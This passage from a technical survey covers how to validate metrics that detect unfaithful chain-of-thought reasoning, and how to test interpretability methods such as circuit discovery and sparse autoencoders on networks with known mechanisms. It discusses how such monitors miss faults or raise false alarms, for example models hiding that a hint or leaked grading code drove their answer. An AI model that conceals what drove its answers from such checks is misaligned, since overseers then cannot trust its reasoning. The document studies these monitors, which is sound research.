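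Checking the faults with a different metric causes a milder version of this problem if both metrics tend to miss the same faults. Suppose 80 of 100 planted faults worked and the metric being tested detects 60 of those 80, so its true score is 75%. An independent check that confirms 90% of the faults that worked, whether or not the metric detects them, would keep 54 of the 60 detected faults and 18 of the 20 missed ones, and the score would still be 75% (54/72). A check that tends to miss the same faults as the metric might keep 54 of the detected faults but only 6 of the missed ones, which would raise the score to 90% (54/60).

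Agreement with an established metric cannot replace a confirmed fault either. Angdembay and colleagues found a signal that had a correlation of 0.87 with step-deletion scores but was no better than chance at predicting the human labels. They call checking a signal against step-deletion scores near-circular, because the step-deletion score is itself a detector.

Confirming a planted fault with separate code doesn't guarantee that the check is independent of the detectors being tested. Kadir (2026), in *EduPluginBench*, planted faults in educational software and admitted a mutant to the benchmark only after a separate program confirmed that the fault was active. The detectors didn't use the labels. Kadir concedes that the confirming program and the detectors aren't fully independent, because both implement the same specification and can inspect the same fields. If the specification leaves something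 out, both may miss it.

Zaman and Srivastava's perplexity check might be similarly connected to the filler test. An explanation that contradicts the prompt may have a high perplexity and also lower the model's confidence, and the filler test mostly compares that confidence when the filler is fixed. Keeping only the pairs that pass the perplexity check could therefore favour the filler test over other metrics.

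In software testing, when an ordinary test kills a mutant, the different output proves that the mutant isn't equivalent to the original program, so testers need to inspect only the survivors. A faithfulness metric, however, can raise a false alarm on a model whose planted fault had no effect. The experimenter therefore has to check the detected faults as well as the missed ones, preferably before running the metric.

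### Choosing an independent check

A good check measures the planted fault through a different operation from the metric's. No single check suits every metric:

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open | Metrics it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a trace | The model can answer without its reasoning | Whether it uses the reasoning when it has some | Truncation, filler, Necessity |
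| Altering a step | Whether the answer follows what the trace says | Whether the model rejected the edit as an obvious mistake | Mistake insertion, step deletion |
| Repeated runs with and without a hint | How much the hint changes the answers | Whether one particular trace relied on the hint | The part of the hint test that looks for a changed answer |
| Internal measurements | Whether the network carries information related to the fault | Whether it uses that information | Metrics that read activations |

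The easiest check is to measure the model's accuracy without a reasoning trace. If the model mostly fails without one, it is unlikely to be ignoring its trace on the questions it gets right, and training meant to make it do so has probably failed. High accuracy is less informative, because a model that can answer without a trace may still use one when it has it.

The most direct test of non-dependence is to alter a reasoning step and see whether the answer changes. The edit should be large enough to change the correct answer and plausible enough that the model doesn't correct it. It also helps to run the same edit on the control, because if the control's answer doesn't change either, the edit may be too weak to reveal anything about the planted fault.

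Internal measurements differ most from the metrics that edit text, but they are hard to interpret. A probe may find information that the network never uses. It must also be trained on labelled examples, and if the labels come from the planting procedure, they will include faults that had no effect.

Changing the activations gives causal evidence. Angdembay and colleagues shifted the activations in 51 of Llama's traces in a direction associated with unfaithful wrong answers. At the largest strength, 22% of the answers changed, compared with 8% for a random direction. But an equally large shift in the opposite direction changed 16%, compared with 20% for the random direction. They consider this weak evidence, and it wouldn't be enough to certify a fault.

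Some faults' effects will remain uncertain after every feasible check, and the score can show this as a range. Suppose a metric detects 60 of 100 planted faults, and the checks confirm that all 60 had a meaningful effect. Of the 40 it missed, the checks confirm that 20 had a meaningful effect and 10 did not, and leave 10 unresolved. If all 10 unresolved faults had a meaningful effect, the metric's score is 60/90, or 67%. If none did, it is 60/80, or 75%.

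## Scoring a metric on planted faults and matched controls

Once the experimenter has confirmed which planted faults worked, they measure the share of those faults that the metric detects and count how many controls it flags. The controls are needed because a metric that flags everything would detect 100% of the faults.

Mittal and Arike planted faults in the 450 approved mathematics solutions from their completeness test and used the same three judge models. A language model rewrote one step of each solution so that it no longer followed from the step before. Each judge read the solution up to that step and decided whether the step followed logically. As a control, each judge did the same with the original step.

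| Judge | Faults detected | False alarms | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 comes first on detections and last after subtracting false alarms.

In a harder version, the judges read the whole solution and had to name the faulty step. They flagged 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but also 40% to 55% of the unaltered ones. GPT-4.1 flagged 89.3% of the altered solutions but named the right step in only 57.6%. A plain detection rate would therefore count about a third of its detections as successes even though they failed to identify the right step.

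### Which question each measure answers

| Measure | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Faulty traces flagged / all faulty traces | How many faults does this threshold catch? |
| False-alarm rate | Controls flagged / all controls | How many sound traces does this threshold flag? |
| AUROC | Compare every faulty trace with every control; share ranked correctly, with ties as half | Can the metric tell faulty traces from sound ones across different questions? |
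| Diagnosticity | Compare each faulty trace only with its matched partner; share ranked correctly | Can the metric pick the more faithful of two traces for the same question? |

Sensitivity and false-alarm rate depend on where the experimenter sets the threshold, while AUROC covers all thresholds at once. For a yes-or-no metric with sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, it reduces to

AUROC = (1 + s − f) / 2

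A metric that flags everything has s = f = 1 and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. On the single-step task, o4-mini scores 0.91 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 0.83.

AUROC and diagnosticity can disagree sharply. Here are invented faithfulness scores for three questions:

| Question | Faithful trace | Unfaithful trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The metric ranks every matched pair correctly, so its diagnosticity is 1. But across all nine possible pairings, the faithful trace scores higher in only six, so AUROC is 0.67. The scores depend mostly on the question, and no single threshold separates the two columns.

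In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) found the same split among metrics for news summaries, where "faithful" means that a summary agrees with its article. They had people introduce one error into each of several hundred summaries, then tested 12 metrics on the original and edited versions. BARTScore ranked the most pairs correctly, 91.9%, but its AUROC was only 0.60. QAFactEval ranked 84.0% correctly and had the highest AUROC, 0.72. BARTScore would be the better choice for picking between two summaries of one article, and QAFactEval for judging whether a single summary is faithful. Someone overseeing a language model usually has one trace per question, so AUROC is more relevant to them.

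### Ranking traces and reading the size of a fault

Halving every score leaves AUROC and diagnosticity unchanged, because both use only the order. A metric can therefore do perfectly on both and still give readings that bear no relation to the size of the fault. Mittal and Arike's completeness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, show the difference:

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
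|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Every judge's average ratings put the four levels in the right order. But the reference rating falls by 1.30 points from the top level to the bottom, and the judges' ratings fall by only 0.61 to 0.87. Someone who took o4-mini's rating of 3.26 at face value would think that fewer than 30% of the middle steps were missing, when half were.

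The judges also rank individual solutions poorly, which is not visible in the averages. Among solutions with 70% of the middle steps missing, the best rank correlation between a judge and the reference was 0.33. A judge's average over hundreds of solutions may be informative even when its rating of a single solution carries little information.

In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) advise reporting both a rank correlation and Pearson's correlation for metrics that have to rank well and also track a quantity. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so it misses a constant error. A judge that rates every solution one point too high still gets a perfect 1. With planted faults of known size, the experimenter can simply report the average error at each size.

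### Ties

Diagnosticity needs a rule for pairs that a metric scores equally. In the earlier version of their fact-editing study, Zaman and Srivastava counted only strict wins, so a tie counted the same as a wrong ranking. This hardly matters for a metric based on probabilities, but a yes-or-no metric ties whenever its result is the same for both explanations. In fact-checking with Qwen, the yes-or-no filler test had a diagnosticity of 0.008, compared with 0.824 for the continuous version.

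The 0.008 looks disastrous, but it only means that the test ranked 0.8% of pairs correctly. The other 99.2% were ties or losses, and Zaman and Srivastava don't report how many were ties. If t is the share of ties, then counting each as half gives

0.008 + t/2, with t between 0 and 0.992

so the score could be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.504. At the lower end, the test almost always prefers the wrong explanation, and reversing it would make it nearly perfect. At the upper end, it is no better or worse than guessing.

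Zaman and Srivastava concluded that continuous versions consistently do better. The filler result in fact-checking supports this, with 0.824 for the continuous version and 0.504 for the yes-or-no version. But in nine of their 16 comparisons, which cover four metrics on four tasks, the yes-or-no version could be the better one if all its unexplained pairs were ties and the continuous version rarely tied.

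The strict rule also makes 0.5 the wrong baseline for a yes-or-no metric. A metric that accepts or rejects each explanation by a fair coin toss wins a pair only when it accepts the faithful explanation and rejects the other, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it accepts 90% of explanations at random, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Counting ties as half a win brings both baselines back to 0.5.

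Even with that correction, a single score doesn't show how often a metric ties or loses. A metric with 10 wins, 90 ties and no losses scores 0.55, and so does one with 55 wins and 45 losses. The first is rarely useful but never wrong, so the experimenter should report wins, ties and losses separately.

Dropping the ties would be worse, since a metric with one win and 99 ties would score 100%. Deutsch and colleagues showed a similar loophole in evaluating machine-translation metrics. The usual procedure skipped any source sentence for which a metric gave every translation the same score, because the correlation was undefined. When they rounded one metric's scores into a few coarse levels, more sentences dropped out and its measured correlation rose greatly.

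Deutsch and colleagues address this by counting a tie as correct when the human scores also tie. Planted-fault experiments could use the same rule for pairs that should tie, such as two controls. Continuous metrics almost never produce exact ties, so the researchers add a calibration procedure that introduces ties into the metrics' scores.

### Small samples and rare faults

If a metric raises no false alarms on 50 controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. With a true rate of r, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − r)⁵⁰, which is 5% when r is 0.058. When there are no false alarms, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of controls, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 controls.

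This calculation assumes that the controls are independent, but traces from the same model or about the same subject tend to resemble one another. Angdembay and colleagues measured how this resemblance affects the 95% interval for one AUROC of 0.651. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recomputes the result. When they resampled individual traces, the interval ran from 0.611 to 0.695. When they resampled whole groups of traces, each from one model and one subject area, it ran from 0.575 to 0.728, almost twice as wide. If the faulty traces come from a handful of training runs, the experimenter should resample the runs.

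How far a user can trust a flag also depends on how common unfaithful traces are. Take a metric with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, and suppose that 5% of traces are unfaithful. Out of 1,000 traces:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 50 | 40 |
| Faithful | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. In a benchmark with equal numbers of faulty and control traces, the same metric would produce 80 correct flags out of every 90, or about 89%. Sensitivity and false-alarm rate can carry over from a benchmark to real use if the traces are similar, but the share of correct flags can't unless unfaithful traces are equally common in both.

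When faults are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the sensitivity. If 5% of steps were faulty, about 32% of o4-mini's flags in the single-step task would be right, compared with 14% of DeepSeek-V3.1's, although DeepSeek-V3.1 catches more faults. Even with no false alarms on the 50 controls, the true false-alarm rate could be 6%. At that rate and the same fault rate, more than half of the flags from a metric with 80% sensitivity would be wrong.

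### The implementation is part of the metric

Young's three classifiers for the hint test gave acknowledgment rates from 69.7% to 82.6% on the same traces, so anyone validating the hint test is also testing a particular classifier.

The two classifiers that disagreed most were Claude Sonnet 4 and what Young calls the pipeline, which combines text patterns with a panel of language models. When the hint was someone's opinion, they gave the same verdict on 56.5% of traces. Two classifiers that guessed independently at the same overall rates would agree on about 53.7%, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.06. In 883 of the 885 traces where they disagreed, the pipeline found an acknowledgment and Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

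Young traces this to a difference in what the classifiers count. A model might write that a professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrived at B. The text patterns count this as an acknowledgment because it mentions the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the trace presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. For hints given as leaked grading code, which left less room for interpretation, the overall rates differed by only 2.9 points.

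The choice of classifier also changes how models rank on faithfulness. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 under the pipeline and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B goes from ninth to third. Young had no human labels and doesn't say which classifier is right, but recommends publishing the full method and reporting the range of results from at least two classifiers.

Planted omissions could help settle the matter. The experimenter would collect traces whose answers depended on the hint, as shown by repeated runs with and without it, and write two versions of each, one that credits the hint and one that leaves it out. They would then measure each classifier's sensitivity and false-alarm rate on these versions, having decided beforehand how to label borderline cases like the professor example. The result would apply only to the classifier and prompt tested, so a different judge model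 would need its own test. Other metrics would also need a new test if the model that writes the paraphrases or inserts the mistakes changed.

### Why agreement between metrics is not validation

If several metrics measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a framework called FaithMATE. They sampled several traces per question, scored them with one metric, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They then measured the trained model with all the metrics.

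They used three small open models, two sets of multiple-choice questions and six metrics: the four tests that edit a trace, CC-SHAP, and the test that makes a model unlearn a reasoning step. Adding up their counts over both sets of questions gives:

| Metric used for training | Metric used for measurement | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One trace-editing test | Another trace-editing test | 96 of 144 |
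| A trace-editing test | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | A trace-editing test or CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

If training had no systematic effect on the other metrics, about half of the cases would improve by chance. Gains therefore carry over, though less reliably among the trace-editing tests than one might expect given how similar those tests are. The cases are not independent trials because they share models and questions. The gains were also small, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training.

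Training on mistake insertion lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the trace changes, while the other three tests reward it for changing its answer.

Sun and colleagues state that they measure agreement between faithfulness metrics and do not verify the metrics' validity, although the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which includes the study as a chapter, presents it as a way to examine their reliability.

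One of their results illustrates the gap. They merged the weight changes from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained on truncation and the other on filler. On one set of questions, the truncation score rose from 0.12 to 0.38, the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38 and the mistake-insertion score from 0.10 to 0.23. The merged model may rely more on its reasoning, but all three scores would also rise if it had become more easily swayed by any change in the text before its answer. The paraphrasing score, which should be zero, went from −0.022 to −0.040. That fits greater sensitivity to any change slightly better, though the shift is small.

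Metrics that share a weakness will agree when they are wrong. Finding out whether the merged model uses its reasoning more would require a model whose dependence on its reasoning trace is known independently of these metrics.

### Baselines, directions and thresholds

A metric can also separate faulty traces from controls by picking up a trivial feature, such as length. On the human-labelled traces that Angdembay and colleagues analysed, counting the steps gave an AUROC of 0.575, and counting only the steps that don't follow from the preceding text gave 0.569. When they used the proportion of unsupported steps instead, performance fell to chance. Planting a fault can easily change the length of a trace, so the experimenter should always test length as a rival metric. Answer correctness is another simple baseline, and a stronger one on these traces.

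The experimenter also has to fix in advance whether a high score means faithful or unfaithful. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, the metric that ranked two models in the wrong order measures how much the answer probabilities shift when the trace is hidden from the model. The difference between the models was statistically significant, but the test was two-sided, so a difference of that size would have been significant in either direction. Angdembay and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.349 for the step-deletion score used as intended and 0.651 for the reversed score, which they label as inverted. If an experimenter chose the better direction for each metric without saying so, no AUROC could fall below 0.5, and pure noise would usually look slightly informative.

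The threshold that works best on one set of planted faults will usually do worse on new ones. It is safer to choose a threshold that flags, say, 5% of a separate set of controls, and then keep it fixed.

Evaluations should also report results by fault type. BLEU, a word-overlap metric, ranked 66.1% of Ma and colleagues' summary pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 87.0% when the error introduced a person or thing that wasn't in the article, but only 39.7% when the error misstated an action using information from the article. A benchmark with a larger share of the first type of error would raise BLEU's overall score.

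The checklist below shows what to report, using an invented metric that scores traces from 0 to 100 for leaving out a hint:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Faults by type and size | Omitted hints only. Large effect on the answer: 72 of 80 flagged. Small effect: 24 of 80 flagged |
| Controls | The same 160 traces with an acknowledgment added: 9 flagged |
| Failed faults | 180 planted; 20 had no measurable effect and were removed before scoring |
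| Ties | 101 wins, 41 ties, 18 losses; diagnosticity 0.76 with ties as half |
| 95% intervals | Large effect: 82% to 95%. Small effect: 21% to 41%. False alarms: 3% to 10% |
| Trivial baselines | AUROC 0.80 for the metric and 0.57 for trace length |
| Direction and threshold | Higher means less faithful; flag above 60, fixed beforehand on 200 other controls |
| Implementation | Judge model, version and full prompt; a second judge flagged 58 of 80, 20 of 80 and 14 controls |

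## Testing interpretability methods on networks whose mechanism is known

Interpretability methods use a network's weights and activations instead of its written reasoning, so they could provide an independent check on a planted fault. But they also lack ground truth, as faithfulness metrics do. A researcher may conclude that one part of a network recognises names and another copies them, but nobody wrote the network, so there is no source code to check this against. One solution is to build a network from source code.

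### Compiling a program into a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text, and each layer in turn reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information between positions, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately.

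Tracr's programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to these layers. An instruction that changes each item separately becomes an MLP layer, and one that selects positions and averages over them becomes an attention head, a unit within an attention layer. The main example computes what fraction of the letters so far are x:

| Instruction | What it does | Result for x, a, c, x | Where it runs |
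|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | Marks every x | 1, 0, 0, 1 | First MLP layer |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Selects each position and all earlier ones | At the third position: 1, 1, 1, 0 | Second attention layer |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | Averages the marks over the selected positions | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | Second attention layer |

Tracr first represents the program as a graph of dependencies between variables and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each instruction into a block of weights from a hand-built library and assigns the blocks to layers in an order that respects these dependencies. Next, it gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and finally writes out the weight matrices.

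The finished network has 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture requires it. The first MLP layer writes a 1 into `is_x` wherever the letter is x. At the third position, the second attention layer gives a weight of about 1/3 to each of x, a and c and almost none to the final x. It averages their `is_x` values (1, 0 and 0) and writes 1/3 into `frac_prevs`. The last MLP layer also does nothing, and the network reads its output from `frac_prevs`.

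Since every number in the network has a known meaning, a researcher can check an interpretability method's results. For example, a probe trained to detect whether the current letter is x would succeed even before the first MLP layer, because the input already identifies the letter. But the averaging step gets this information only from the copy in `is_x`. A researcher who inferred the averaging step's source from the probe's success could be wrong, and could find the mistake by checking the known mechanism.

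RASP is awkward to write, so in *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried having language models write the programs. They chose 121 simple algorithms and asked a version of GPT-4 to implement them. It got 49 right, and they wrote the other 72 by hand. They checked each program's output against that of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, then compiled the program into a network and ran the same inputs through it. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP functions, and the longest uses 43.

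### Why compiled networks may mislead

Most weights in a compiled network are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions. Trained networks have few zero weights and seem to store many features in overlapping directions (superposition). A method that reads one dimension at a time could therefore do well on a compiled network and fail on a trained one. For this reason, Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

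Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained networks should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failing on compiled networks would count against it. This is plausible but not guaranteed because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, a method might rely on some property that trained networks have and compiled ones lack.

They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A sorting network stayed nearly perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). It apparently stored each item's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each possible position. Training a network to give the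 right answers and to imitate each layer's output didn't guarantee that it kept the known mechanism.

### Retraining a network while keeping its circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train new networks from scratch to follow the mechanism of a compiled one, using interchange intervention training. They first choose which part of the new network should do the job of each part of the compiled one, and these chosen parts form the circuit. During training, they run both networks on one input, but replace the activations of one matched part in each network with that part's activations on a second input. They penalise the new network if its output differs from the compiled network's.

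Suppose the first input is x, a, c and the second is a, x, x. The x-counting program returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 for the first input. If `is_x` comes from the second input instead, it returns 0, 1/2, 2/3. The new network's output has to change in the same way when the experimenter swaps the part assigned to `is_x`, so the network must use that part to carry the marks.

This method never swaps the parts outside the circuit, so the training would not penalise two attention heads there that each had a large effect on the output but cancelled each other out. Gupta and colleagues introduced a strict variant that also swaps those parts and penalises any change in the output. When they swapped individual parts after training, several parts outside the circuit still affected the output in the ordinary version, but such parts had almost no effect in the strict version.

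InterpBench has 86 of these networks. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of them to compare circuit discovery methods, which try to find the connections that produce a behaviour. ACDC works backwards from the output, intervening on connections and removing those that make little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the importance of all connections at once, and its variant EAP-IG averages gradients over several points. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over either the network's parts or its connections.

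They scored each method by its AUROC for telling true connections from false ones. The table gives the chance that ACDC's AUROC on a randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's on another random choice, where 0.5 means no difference:

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, parts | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
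| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the version of subnetwork probing that masks parts. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. ACDC's advantage over the other two methods is small at best. Gupta and colleagues describe their test as unpaired, but with 16 networks an unpaired test couldn't give a p-value of 0.03 for a 0.54 chance of ACDC beating connection masking. The p-values look like those of a paired test, which would mean that ACDC's lead over connection masking was slight but fairly consistent.

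The way the networks were trained may also have affected the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because they had trained them to perfect scores, and suggest that the small gradients hurt the methods that rely on them. ACDC intervenes on activations, much as the training did, so its lead over plain EAP might be smaller on ordinary networks.

### How far retraining answers the objection

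Retraining largely solves the problem of sparse weights. For the x-counting task, Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of the compiled and strictly retrained networks with that of an ordinarily trained network. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the retrained one.

They also removed the parts that ACDC had rejected at various thresholds and measured the remaining accuracy. On five tasks, the correlation between this accuracy and that of ordinarily trained networks was 0.80 for the strictly retrained networks and 0.57 for the compiled ones.

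Retraining doesn't solve the problem of overlapping features. Each InterpBench network performs one small task. Gupta and colleagues say that such a network has too few features to show superposition, so they didn't use the networks to test sparse autoencoders, which are designed to separate overlapping features.

### Asking agents to explain a known circuit

Finding a circuit does not show what each of its parts does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues built a benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 InterpBench circuits with 163 parts. They labelled each part with one of five roles and a short description, based on the original RASP program.

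Their agent receives the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. It inspects a part's activations, proposes what the part does, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the network. It can try up to three hypotheses per part. They ran it with four language models, all now behind the leading ones:

| Model | Roles correct | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error |
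|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look because 72 of the 163 parts have the label "mapper", so an agent that always chose it would get 44% right. The descriptions are a harder test, and the best average score was only 0.59.

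The models were usually weaker at testing hypotheses than at forming them. On a sample of 17 parts, human raters gave GPT-5.4 the highest marks for its test plans, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code but weaker plans.

An agent may be able to identify the task from the examples alone, without examining the network. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified 77% of them, the same as their own agent using the same model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four. A benchmark for interpretability agents should therefore include a baseline that is given only the examples.

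Khan and colleagues also tested their agent on a ten-part circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model. Human raters judged eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini had the highest description score on the benchmark, but on Llama it often treated a part that merely correlated with the answer as a cause of it. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that a good score on the small networks may not carry over to ordinarily trained models.

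### More than one correct circuit

Even when we know how a network gets the right answers, a method might find another explanation that passes the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

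One study removed every possible combination of neurons and connections from a tiny network that computes XOR, and found 85 different circuits that still computed it perfectly on their own. It then tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but no network had exactly one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

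These networks were trained in the ordinary way, which doesn't determine where the computation happens. Strict interchange training narrows the possible locations, because swapping activations outside the intended circuit should then change nothing. But whether a part outside the circuit matters can depend on how it is removed. In Gupta and colleagues' network for comparing the frequencies of opening and closing brackets, swapping activations outside the circuit had almost no effect, but setting them to zero changed 75% of the outputs for the median part. A method that works by zeroing activations might therefore include those parts in the circuit, which would be scored as an error on the benchmark.

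Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Replacing activations with their averages is gentler, and doing this to one part at a time had little effect. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced every part outside the x-counting circuit at once, none of the outputs stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, and 84% were within 0.25. These errors are large for a fraction between 0 and 1. The parts outside the circuit may have compensated for one another when only one was replaced, although so many replacements could also disrupt a network whose circuit is exactly as intended. Later InterpBench networks were trained with a revised procedure that swaps several outside parts at once to discourage such compensation.

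A fairer benchmark would run each proposed circuit through a fixed set of interventions and accept any circuit that passes. It would report this result separately from the circuit's overlap with the intended one. A method that finds a working alternative would then score low on overlap but wouldn't count as a failure.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes comparing networks by algorithm instead of by circuit. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 networks from each. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering parts outside its circuit. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant's internal representations should be about as close to the other network's as to those of the network it came from.

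On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks built from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs that mixed sorting with counting averaged 0.01. The measure can therefore give related algorithms intermediate scores. But making the variants requires knowing which parts of the network lie outside the circuit, so on a trained network the measure depends on the kind of circuit analysis that a benchmark is supposed to check.

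### Testing sparse autoencoders on known features

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches one feature the network uses. To test this, researchers can skip the network and generate activations by adding up features they chose themselves.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) packed 3,200 random features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Good reconstruction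 is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

They also tested autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model whose true features are unknown. As a control, they trained versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
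| How well a language model can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features (sparse probing) | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The figures for variance and editing come from a partly random version, whose directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. Training could still shape these directions considerably, since one at the 0.8 limit has a learned component equal to 60% of its length (√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6). With completely fixed random directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. So the editing test can detect fully random directions, but it doesn't separate a trained autoencoder from one whose directions stayed close to their random starting points.

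*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used known features to test the benchmarks. The activations came from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates them from 16,384 features, some correlated or arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders and measured how closely each one's directions matched the true features. A good benchmark should rank the autoencoders in the same order as this measure does.

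Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 features per probe, its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the type of concept. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features tied to one class and checks whether accuracy drops only for that class. At its standard setting, its correlation with true quality was −0.03.

The most instructive failure was the spurious correlation removal benchmark, which trains a classifier on two concepts that always occur together, then checks whether removing features linked to the unwanted concept corrects the classifier. With the standard setting of 10 removed features, the benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the autoencoders' true quality. However, it ranked a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin had built directly from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 removed features, the correlation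 was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

Without the perfect autoencoder, readers might have taken the 0.65 as validation. Experiments on faithfulness metrics could include a similar case, such as an arithmetic model that always follows its written step, and check that no faulty model scores higher than that model.

Sparse probing has a different weakness, which is that flawed autoencoders can also score highly. On a task of detecting a single known feature, nearly every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 with 16 features per probe, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On Gemma, Korznikov and colleagues found that completely fixed random directions could match a trained autoencoder's score of 0.70 with one feature per probe. They suggest that among tens of thousands of directions, some will align with almost any concept by chance. Sparse probing can help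 rank autoencoders, but a high score doesn't establish that an autoencoder is good unless random directions score much lower on the same test.

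## From single faults to combined and real ones: evidence from software testing

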